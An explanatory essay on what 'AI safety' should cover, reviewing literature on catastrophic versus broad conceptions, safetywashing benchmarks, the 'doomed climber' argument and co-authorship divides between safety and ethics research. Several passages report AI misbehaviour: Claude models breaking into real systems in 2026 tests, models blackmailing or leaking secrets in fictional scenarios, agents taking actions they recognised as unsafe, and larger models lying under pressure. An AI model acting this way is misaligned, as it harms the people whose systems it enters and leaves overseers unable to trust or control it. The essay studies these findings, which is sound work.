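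Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later study, "Bridging the Gap", provides a rough check on the first. They added 1,397 papers from laboratories, institutes and individual researchers, up to July 2025, for a total of 1,780, and again left out blog posts. Misspecification replaced noise and outliers as the most common type of risk. A new category, for dangers in particular domains, included biochemical weapons and AI-assisted coups. They also changed how they sorted papers, so the new sources may not explain the whole difference.

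Silva and Oduro's results support the review, which is unexpected because their definition follows the companies' catastrophe-focused frameworks. Only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming (an AI that secretly works against its developers), dangerous capabilities or biological risk. About 72% were about interpretability, alignment training or *red-teaming*, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. So even with a narrow definition and more recent papers, most published safety research consists of experiments on present models.

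It is harder to say why researchers do these experiments. Someone may study current chatbots because she is worried about future ones, and Silva and Oduro, who read only titles and abstracts, might not see that motive. They found that 37% of the safety abstracts described no harm, and that 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, not counting general references to catastrophe. This makes the Safety Conception hard to apply, because it defines the field by the harm its members want to prevent. For the 37%, one would have to ask the researchers what harm they had in mind.

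Kasirzadeh also answers two objections to the broad view. The first is that fixes for present systems won't work on a superintelligent one. She replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict rules. That comparison fits self-driving cars better than loss of control, because aviation engineers learned from crashes and nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. The second objection is that talk of extinction attracts attention and money. Kasirzadeh accepts that focus is valuable, but thinks it does harm when it crowds out other research. She also thinks visible successes now would help sustain long-term work.

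### Lazar and Nelson

Two years before Harding and Kirk-Giannini's article, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, called in *Science* for a wider kind of AI safety. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they noted that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

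Lazar and Nelson's complaint is partly about method, and someone who cares only about catastrophes could agree with it. A company might develop an excellent test for deceptive models and still need managers who are willing to delay a product when a model fails. But they also include more in AI safety than Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who put many questions about power and legitimacy outside it. Lazar and Nelson wrote that advanced digital technology, if left unchecked, becomes a means of pursuing power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making advanced AI safe includes reducing the risks to those values.

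Nelson later told Albergotti that the broad sense was the original one. She said that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always defined safety broadly, and that the British government was trying to narrow it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Their case is stronger for the phrase itself, since Muehlhauser was using it in 2012 for work on preventing extinction. Nelson may still be right that people were making algorithms safer in a broad sense before anybody called it AI safety.

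Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, think both sides have stretched the word "safety". They start from safety engineering, where a system is safe if it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. They borrow the idea of *concept creep* from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to broaden in meaning. Psychologists in the 1970s used "bullying" for repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. The word has since spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and to milder acts, such as single incidents. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has broadened in the same two ways, and now covers injustice and existential risk, which are new kinds of harm, as well as low mood and anxiety, which are milder than the severe psychological injuries that engineers already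 counted.

It is odd to call extinction a new kind of harm, since mass death damages human health, which is a traditional safety concern. Fearnley and Habli explain that existential risk also includes people losing the power to shape their own future. That is a fair point about a permanent AI takeover that left most people alive, but extinction would still be a traditional safety problem. The unfamiliar task for engineers is assessing a danger that has never occurred.

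Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the spread is good or bad overall. They hope it will improve *safety cases*, the structured arguments that developers in industries such as nuclear power use to show that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. A developer who can no longer assume that "harm" means injury has to say which harms she considered and who would bear the remaining risk. But if every problem is a safety problem, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to do. They quote John Tasioulas, the director of an AI ethics institute at Oxford, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun".

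The Safety Conception partly escapes this criticism because it covers only harm, but how far it does so depends on what counts as harm. If failing to respect any human right is a harm, the Safety Conception will include most of what Tasioulas wanted to exclude.

### Objections to a broad label

In March 2024, Albergotti collected several complaints about the widening of "AI safety". Yudkowsky wanted separate names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for making banks' AI systems lend fairly, saying it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, advised people to name the particular danger they mean, so that someone worried about deepfakes would say "deepfakes".

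This is good advice for a conversation, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept it, since a broad field can have precisely named parts. "Medicine" covers both cancer and broken legs, and doctors rarely confuse them. People who worry about extinction are more concerned that less alarming problems will take over the shared name, along with the money and attention that go with it. If a company announces that it has doubled its spending on AI safety, but spends all the new money on making chatbots more polite, a reader who takes "safety" to mean preventing extinction will be misled.

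Yudkowsky also guessed that people who work on AI bias were broadening every term for efforts to prevent extinction in order to end those efforts. The history of "AI safety" counts against this as a general explanation. Krueger, who shares his fear of extinction, says that people worried about extinction broadened the term themselves to gain respectability.

Other critics feared that the broad label would politicise AI safety. Someone who attended a meeting of the White House's advisory committee on AI told Albergotti that the wide definition grouped content moderation, which is inherently political, with supposedly non-political work such as preventing biological weapons. Conservatives might then see all of AI safety as "woke AI". Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, was already complaining that there was an obvious difference between protecting civilisation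 and deciding whether an image generator shows enough Muslim women in headscarves when asked for a car mechanic. He accused people preoccupied with diversity of confusing the two on purpose.

Solana is right that these are different problems, but he chose an easy example. A sentencing tool that adds months to Black defendants' prison terms also raises a question about race, and it does far more damage than an unrepresentative picture of a mechanic. The political fear is more serious, because it could come true even if the people who hold it are wrong about which harms matter. A legislator who dislikes content moderation may vote against a bill on "AI safety" without reading the part about pathogens. But the narrow label is politically risky too, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh observe, because it may lose the votes of legislators who find the idea of extinction absurd.

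Albergotti sided with the critics. He compared AI safety to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. He thought nobody would want OSHA to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well. The comparison is persuasive for agencies, which need clear duties and staff with particular skills, but less so for a research field, where nobody has to work on everything and specialists in one harm may learn from specialists in another.

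### "Responsible AI"

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and educator, would rather drop the term "AI safety". In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, Ng (2025) says he wants to stamp out harmful uses such as fake sexual images of real people, but thinks the term wrongly suggests that the technology itself can be unsafe. He was writing during a summit in Paris at which the American vice president, J. D. Vance, had said he was not there to talk about AI safety, and Ng was pleased by Vance's emphasis on opportunity.

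Ng asks readers to imagine a campaign for "laptop safety". A person can do terrible things with a laptop, but this doesn't make laptops unsafe, and Ng thinks AI is a similar general tool. He admits that some products are unsafe in themselves, such as an aeroplane that is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. He says the term "responsible AI" emphasises the people who build and use applications.

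The aeroplane example is a problem for Ng, because some AI systems are more like aeroplanes than laptops. During tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real systems, which is roughly as if a laptop had broken into other people's computers while its owner was using it for something else. Ng could say that such an agent is an application and that the testers used it irresponsibly. But Anthropic partly blamed the models' alignment, and a flaw in alignment is much more like a fault in an aeroplane's construction than a pilot's error.

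Changing the label wouldn't settle the argument about scope either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "responsible AI" to cover both AI safety and AI ethics, so a funder of responsible AI would still have to choose between work on fake images and work on loss of control. Ng clearly has a preference, since he dismisses the fears discussed at the 2023 summit as science fiction, but his dismissal is a forecast about AI and doesn't follow from his point about laptops.

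### A broad field with narrow meetings

In *Breaking Down AI Safety*, Hung (2025) accepts a definition about as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, ranging from existential risk to privacy and inequality. But he thinks that large international meetings on all of these topics lead to shallow discussion, because people misunderstand which risk the others are talking about. He wants to keep the large meetings and add specialised ones, such as a conference on fairness in algorithms or a working group on the privacy of training data. Participants should find it easier to agree on a narrow question, and could then take their conclusions back to the large meetings.

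Hung's plan fits badly with the recommendation that everyone publish and present in the same places. In "Bridging the Gap", Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that if one group handles fairness and another handles alignment, they may never discuss how the two interact, even if they share a building. Each group may then reinvent the other's ideas, and problems that involve both may go unstudied. Silva and Oduro found some papers on one such problem, which is that methods developers use to make language models less toxic can work badly for speakers of African American English. An engineer who attended only the alignment sessions might never hear that her model's safety training was causing this harm, and a fairness researcher who skipped those sessions might not know how to change the training.

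## Does preventing existential catastrophe need different research from making AI systems safe?

Research that helps self-driving cars detect obstacles in fog makes them safer, but it doesn't obviously help prevent human extinction. If the two aims need different research, people who want to prevent extinction have a practical reason to form their own field, whatever "safety" means, but a separate field would duplicate a lot of work if the research is mostly the same.

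### Three claims in ARCHES

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, made three claims about how the two aims are related.

The first was that the AI systems of the day could not cause an existential catastrophe, because they could do too little and people used them for too few things. Hardly anyone disputed this in 2020. In 2026, METR still thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low, for a similar reason, but it needed a long review to conclude this.

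Their second claim was that solutions to present safety problems might help with existential safety, but only if they also work on much more capable systems. Solutions that don't can do harm by making people feel falsely secure. Suppose a company has experienced staff approve every plan an AI system makes, and this works well for delivery routes. If the company later uses the same procedure for a system whose plans nobody on the staff can understand, the staff may keep approving them, and managers will keep believing that somebody has checked. Critch and Krueger thought that finding out which methods carry over to more capable systems was itself an important source of research problems.

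The third claim was that some problems people don't usually call safety problems, such as unfairness and a lack of accountability, could become existential. A welfare office that doesn't let anyone contest its software's decisions treats some people unjustly. If AI systems ran most of the economy and nobody could contest their decisions either, humanity might have lost control of its future.

Critch and Krueger then examined 29 research directions and the possible bad side effects of each. They remarked that leaving out every direction that had any would have produced a very empty document. They didn't say which directions mattered most.

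### Critch's ranking

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gave ten existing fields "entirely subjective" scores for how much they help prevent existential catastrophe. Interpretability and accountability each got 8 out of 10, and fairness got 6. Robustness to changing conditions got 1, and so did preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want.

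The low score is surprising because preference learning is a large part of alignment research. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to sell products and advertisements, so progress would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave governments less time to agree on treaties. Critch was also more worried about many AI systems interacting than about any one of them. Even if each served its owner faithfully, together they might make society too fast and complicated for people to govern. Fairness research at least starts from the fact that people's interests differ.

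Critch's other reason for valuing fairness and interpretability was political. If a regulator asks companies to explain their systems' decisions, and the necessary techniques are ten years away, the companies can say the demand is impossible to meet. This is much harder to say once somebody has published the techniques. Critch thought preparing for such demands was the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety.

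The reliability needed also depends on scale. Suppose people perform some operation with AI a million times, and any one failure could be disastrous. To be even 55% sure that all of the operations will be safe, they need to be about 99.99994% sure of each. A method that fails once in 10,000 attempts may be good enough for a product, but here it would fail about a hundred times.

In the comments, Paul Christiano questioned the low scores. Critch had assumed that companies release a system once it reaches a fixed standard of reliability, so better research would lead to earlier releases but not safer systems. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities at once, so a firm that found reliability easier to achieve might sell a slower but more reliable robot. Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than other factors in these decisions that treating it as the only one is roughly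 right.

Christiano also argued for alignment research directly, saying that it gives developers more control over what their AI systems try to do. He warned that AI systems might try to do things nobody wants, which would be very bad if they were much more competent than people. Critch answered that the most likely causes of an existential catastrophe lay elsewhere, and that strengthening every individual with a loyal AI system might even hasten one. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, doubted that public demands for accountability would reliably be good, since established companies often capture their regulators and use the rules against new competitors.

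Critch was right that companies would want preference learning, which now helps make chatbots follow instructions. Their interest weakens the case for spending charitable money on it. But it doesn't refute Christiano's argument, because a technique that stops AI systems from acting against everyone's wishes is valuable even if companies also profit from it.

### Safety compared with capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a test in 2022 that relies less on forecasts about society. Under this test, researchers who say a method makes AI safer should measure how much it improves both some aspect of safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy at recognising ordinary images. The method passes if it improves safety by more than ordinary progress would have.

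Their reason is that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model notices inputs unlike those in its training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by building a better classifier. Other methods pass because they improve detection and leave accuracy about the same. Similarly, a model can become more truthful by learning more facts, which is ordinary progress, or by becoming more honest about what it already believes.

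Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "safety-capabilities ratio", but nobody knows how many points of anomaly detection would make up for one point of accuracy, so the test is clearest when capability hardly changes.

Hendrycks and Mazeika considered three objections. Some researchers say they have to advance capabilities to study the problems of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that many important problems can be studied without doing so, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway. Some research teams say they have the purest motives and so must stay ahead of their rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that nobody can count on keeping such a lead, and that the money might reduce risk more if it went to safety research. Other people fear that safety work will make models seem safer than they are, so that companies deploy them earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika agreed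 that researchers should guard against this in future, but pointed out that many companies in 2022 had no credible safety effort.

### "Safetywashing"

In 2024, Hendrycks, Mazeika and ten colleagues, led by Richard Ren and Steven Basart, applied a related idea to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, shares its title with Scholl's earlier post but uses the word more narrowly, to mean passing off an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

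They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put these in a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled the columns so that each had the same average and spread. Then they found the set of weights, *w*, that made the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible (statisticians call this the first principal component). The capabilities score of model *i* is its weighted total:

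Capabilities scoreᵢ = (B·w)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. Finally, they compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

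The table gives a selection of their results. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions, for experiments on oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
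| Unequal treatment of social groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

The first four benchmarks failed because a company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. The other five passed. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks mostly track capability.

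Depending on how researchers measure calibration, the result can also reflect accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, adds calibration error to the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Lower scores are better, so a perfectly calibrated model that is right 99% of the time, which scores about 0.01, beats an equally well calibrated model that is right 60% of the time, which scores 0.24. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The score is still useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model.

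Some of the results are unsurprising. GPQA is a hard science exam, so capable models are likely to do well on it. The result for biological weapons is almost guaranteed, because a model that knows more biology usually knows more dangerous biology. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

The results are hard to reconcile with a division between existential safety and social harms. Several of the researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI, yet most of the bias benchmarks passed their test and the main benchmarks for alignment with human preferences failed. Critch also ranked fairness above preference learning, though for different reasons.

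Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research, but their evidence doesn't show that. MT-Bench has 80 questions and tests whether people would like a system's answers, not whether the system would seize power, so its failure isn't evidence against alignment theory.

### Later tests of the same idea

"Safetywashing" tested models such as Llama-3 70B, which are far behind today's, so its scores are out of date. Later studies support its warning but do not support a fixed relationship between capability and safety.

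In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and others helped fill one gap by testing honesty. They put models under pressure to lie and checked whether the answers contradicted what the models otherwise appeared to believe. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (the correlation between computing power and honesty was −59.9%). In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), other researchers improved honesty without using a larger model. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B as it wrote, which raised its honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. Hendrycks and Mazeika would also want to know how the adjustment affected the model's other abilities.

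Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −44% between knowledge and safety. The correlation weakened to −16% when the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, and it was slightly positive among the 19 new ones. The correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 8% to 34% as the group grew. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety from one developer to another. This is consistent with developers' choices affecting safety, though Wang and colleagues warn that their data don't establish a cause.

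They also examined a safety benchmark that asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the official measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% reduce safety to a rate of passes and failures, ignoring how severe each failure is. This matters especially for existential safety, because a model that is rude twice could score worse than one that once explains how to spread a plague.

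### The doomed climber

Even a real improvement in safety might encourage people to build or release more powerful systems. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use this worry to argue that safety measures can increase existential risk.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a friend should refuse to give it to her. The argument about AI has four premises:

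1. AI will suffer a safety failure, for example one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators, and that nearly perfect safety takes far more precision than destruction does. They add that AI might help with protection, but if its powers to protect and to harm are evenly matched, harm will sooner or later prevail by chance, and the later this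 happens, the worse it will be.

Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to reduce the harm, as a net does for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation also depends on fallible people and cannot bring back the dead. They do allow that it might be a great idea to use measures that both help prevent failure and limit its harm, like handles fixed to the rock that a climber can use to avoid falling or to slow a fall.

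Holists object to judging everything by the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and the police can save only the village. The police should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack would then be the larger one on the town. The article replies that AI is different because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen anyway. A small disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a large one.

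The argument depends on the possibility that a small disaster would change what people do next. If the climber falls from four feet, breaks her wrist and tries again when it heals, refusing her the chalk has only postponed the high fall. Suppose instead that an early AI disaster would kill 10,000 people and persuade everyone to stop developing AI, while a safety measure would prevent that disaster and let development continue until AI could kill all 8 billion people. The measure would then lead to more deaths on average if the later disaster had a chance of more than one in 800,000. The argument can therefore hold even if the later disaster is very unlikely.

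It also applies only to some safety measures. Chalk mainly helps people climb, and its equivalent in AI would probably fail Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. A LessWrong commenter objected that the safety measure many people most want is a pause in development, which is more like asking the climber to come down.

Other versions of the worry don't assume that failure is certain. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger described a "ditch of danger", where a system is aligned well enough to make money but not well enough to be trusted. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but the owner of a partly aligned one has a reason to deploy it, because the owner keeps the profits and shares the risk of extinction with everyone else.

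Wei Dai argued in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) that company leaders and politicians may refuse to deploy AI while they can see an unsolved problem. Solving the problems they understand could therefore lead them to deploy it while problems they don't understand remain unsolved. Dai concluded that making those other problems understandable to them is more valuable than solving the ones they already understand.

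Several commenters doubted that leaders wait for obvious faults to be fixed. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release systems with obvious faults anyway, fixing those faults makes the systems safer without hastening their release by much. Dai also acknowledged a reply, in the spirit of Christiano's work, that researchers may have to align present models to learn how to align more capable ones.

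### The case for continuity

Small and large failures often have the same causes, and some precautions work against both. Hendrycks and Mazeika list several that engineers in other dangerous industries have used for decades. Under the *principle of least privilege*, for example, a system gets only the access it needs, so an AI agent that books flights can't see the payroll. This restriction prevents an expensive mistake today and would remove one route to serious damage if the agent were much more capable. Engineers can also add several layers of defence, or divide a task so that no single system controls all of it.

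*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that limiting what a system can reach and do may reduce existential risk while preserving the system's useful abilities. Such limits do well on Hendrycks and Mazeika's test because they don't make the model more capable.

There is also a case for starting safety work early. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate for the American defence department that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. The designers of many early internet protocols left out security, which still causes problems.

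Some researchers have presented the same work both as making AI systems safe and as preventing existential catastrophe. In 2021, Hendrycks and three colleagues published a list of problems in machine-learning safety for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of extinction. Hendrycks and a co-author later presented many of the same areas as ways to reduce existential risk. Critch and Krueger expected most research relevant to existential safety to be relevant to smaller problems too, and called this "a feature, not a bug".

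The case has become stronger because researchers can now observe behaviour that people worried about extinction once discussed mostly in theory. In Wang and colleagues' scenarios, Mistral-Large chose to blackmail or leak in 85% of decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found several studies in which agents took actions they had recognised as unsafe. Telling the agents to be careful usually reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%. The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 affected real computer systems.

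A researcher who wants to prevent a takeover can therefore test some of her ideas on models that companies already sell, and her results may also protect current users. But Critch and Krueger's warning about false security still applies. A method that stops a model from openly blackmailing people may not work on one that can hide what it is doing. A barrier that contains today's agents may also fail to contain a system that understands computers better than the people who built the barrier.

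### Work that serves both aims

Access limits, isolation and monitoring are the strongest candidates for serving both aims, provided that engineers keep testing them against more capable systems. Honesty research is also a strong candidate, since it can protect customers from false answers and evaluators from false reports, and models don't seem to become honest just by getting larger. Interpretability probably serves both aims too, but Critch expected companies to use it to speed up their own development. Critch later argued in *Safety isn’t safety without a social model* (2024) that whether any technical field helps humanity depends on how people apply it.

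Helping self-driving cars see through fog, by contrast, is a road safety problem. Solving it saves lives, and carmakers have a strong incentive to pay for it, but it does little to reduce the risk of extinction unless the method also helps much more powerful systems cope with unfamiliar conditions. Patching one known fault in one chatbot is similarly limited.

Other research mainly helps prevent catastrophe. Researchers need to find out whether people can supervise systems whose reasoning they can't follow, and how large numbers of AI systems will behave when they interact. A company can sell a good product today without answering either question, so it has less reason to fund this research.

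Alignment with the user is harder to classify. It makes products better and should reduce the chance that AI acts against everyone's wishes, but it does nothing to stop a user with terrible aims. Kirk-Giannini acknowledges this limit in his work with Simon Goldstein on safer AI agents, which deals with loss of control and explicitly excludes malicious users. Fairness and accountability research already helps people whom software treats badly. Whether it also helps prevent an existential catastrophe depends on whether Critch is right that the main danger comes from a society of AI systems that nobody can govern.

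## Do the researchers form one field or several?

The same people often use both "AI risk" and "AI safety", so it would be hard to measure a division between users of the two terms. The studies that count papers and co-authors compare AI safety with AI ethics instead. This comparison is the nearest measurable proxy for the dispute over scope, because AI ethics researchers mostly work on harms that a narrow definition of safety leaves out. The proxy is imperfect, since someone who studies biased sentencing tools may have no opinion about what "AI safety" should mean.

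### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller released *Mind the Gap!* in December 2025 and published it the following July. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

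They scored each paper by dividing its safety matches by all its matches. A paper was pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored anything in between. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. They labelled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers together.

They then drew a network linking any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out everyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1% of links joined two members of the same group. This share measures *homophily*, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In a second network, which linked papers that shared an author, it was 71.2%.

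A high figure can arise even if researchers don't prefer co-authors from their own group. If nearly everybody worked on safety, for example, nearly every link would join two safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller therefore compared the real networks with random ones (null models). In one version, they kept the links but shuffled the labels. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but picked the co-authors at random. They ran each version 1,000 times, and very few of the random networks were as divided as the real ones.

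### The missing authors

Roytburg and Miller conclude that over 80% of collaborations take place within either safety or ethics. This is surprising because, in their table, only 27% of the 4,564 authors in the network are pure safety and 22% are pure ethics, while the other 51% are mixed. Whether the conclusion holds depends on how they counted links with mixed authors. They don't explain this, but readers can work out part of the answer from their percentages.

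Suppose safety authors have 1,000 links with each other. These make up 73.5% of all links involving a safety author, so about 361 links must lead elsewhere. Among links involving an ethics author, 68.2% stay within ethics. If the same 361 links are the remaining 31.8%, ethics authors have about 773 links with each other. The share of links within a group is then

(1,000 + 773) / (1,000 + 773 + 361) = 83.1%

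which is exactly the published figure. The same method reproduces every other row of their homophily results to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The calculation therefore seems to have only two kinds of author in it.

Roytburg and Miller may have left out every link with a mixed author, in which case the 83.1% covers only collaborations among the 2,236 specialists and excludes the 2,328 people who have worked on both subjects. Or they may have assigned each mixed author to the nearer field, so that a paper by two mixed authors could count as a collaboration within one field. Either way, the figure doesn't show that four-fifths of all collaborations are between specialists in the same field.

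But the 51% figure probably overstates how many researchers move between the fields, because the "mixed" label is easy to get. A researcher with nine papers on jailbreaks and one on fairness counts as mixed. An ethics paper can also count as mixed because it uses an ordinary word, since the safety keywords include "testing" and "validation". The label also becomes more likely with every paper a person writes, and only about 9% of researchers with a single paper have it.

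The specialists are still separated, since 83% of the links are within a group, compared with about 51% if people with these numbers of links had paired off at random. However, the random figure is easy to exceed, because people usually write papers with their supervisors and with colleagues in the same laboratory, and laboratories specialise. Researchers in computer vision and speech recognition would probably look divided by this test too, and without such a comparison it is hard to say whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart.

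### The bridges between them

The other well-known result in *Mind the Gap!* comes from the shortest chains of co-authors between safety authors and ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller found that 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of people. The paper describes this as 5% of papers carrying more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the table behind the claim is about authors, not papers.

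But when they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 86.4%, because well-connected people lie on most of the short routes between any two groups, much as a few big airports handle most connecting flights. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is statistically significant but small, so it is poor evidence that the link between safety and ethics is especially fragile.

They also report that the top 1% of authors carried 58% of the chains, and that this share fell to zero when they removed the 100 best-connected people. That drop was almost inevitable, because 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, fewer than the 100 removed. The share also fell to zero in the random networks.

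Their measurements of distance are better evidence of a gap. They could connect 16.9% of the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author within five steps, where each step goes from one person to a co-author. With shuffled labels, they would have expected 21.5%. But the figure was 23.6% for two safety authors and only 15.0% for two ethics authors. Ethics researchers were thus slightly harder to connect with each other than with safety researchers, which would be surprising if ethics were a closed community.

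### Whether papers discuss the other field

A researcher can take another field seriously without coauthoring papers with anyone in it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for signs of this in the texts of papers. The latest version of "Bridging the Gap", from October 2026, covers 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They had GPT-6 Luna, a language model, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it *engages* with the other field's positions and how far it *integrates* the other field's concerns into its own work. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four combinations of high and low scores.

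| Combination | What the paper does | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignores the other field or mentions it in passing | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Places the other field's concerns beside its own without discussing its arguments | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discusses the other field and treats some problem as belonging to both | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
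| Radical confrontation | Discusses the other field and rejects its way of seeing things | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

(The total is 3,536 because they couldn't get the full text of 19 papers.)

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Some of their authors knew of the other field, because the category includes the 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers that mention it without going further. Many of the rest had no reason to mention it. For example, discussing discrimination wouldn't improve the science in a paper about robots that learn by trial and error. As with co-authorship, a comparison with another pair of neighbouring fields would help, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't provide one.

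When the two sides do engage, they do so differently. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing, for example by arguing that fears of losing control of AI assume that it works better than it often does. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to mention the other field's concerns alongside their own without discussing them further. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that this may reflect recent calls for sociotechnical research on safety, which some researchers have followed without going deeply into AI ethics. Only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers rejected the other field's framing, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

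The scores are less certain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the papers, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare categories. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good. Where they disagreed with the model, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the human judgments were no longer independent of the model's.

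The check is also weak for the disengaged papers, because they read only 100 of them. If the model had wrongly labelled one in fifty of these papers as disengaged, the sample would contain about two mistakes, but the whole collection would contain about 67, enough to raise the number of engaged papers from 163 to 230. Well over 90% of the papers would still be disengaged, so the general picture would hold, but comparisons between the rare categories might change.

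### Problems they share

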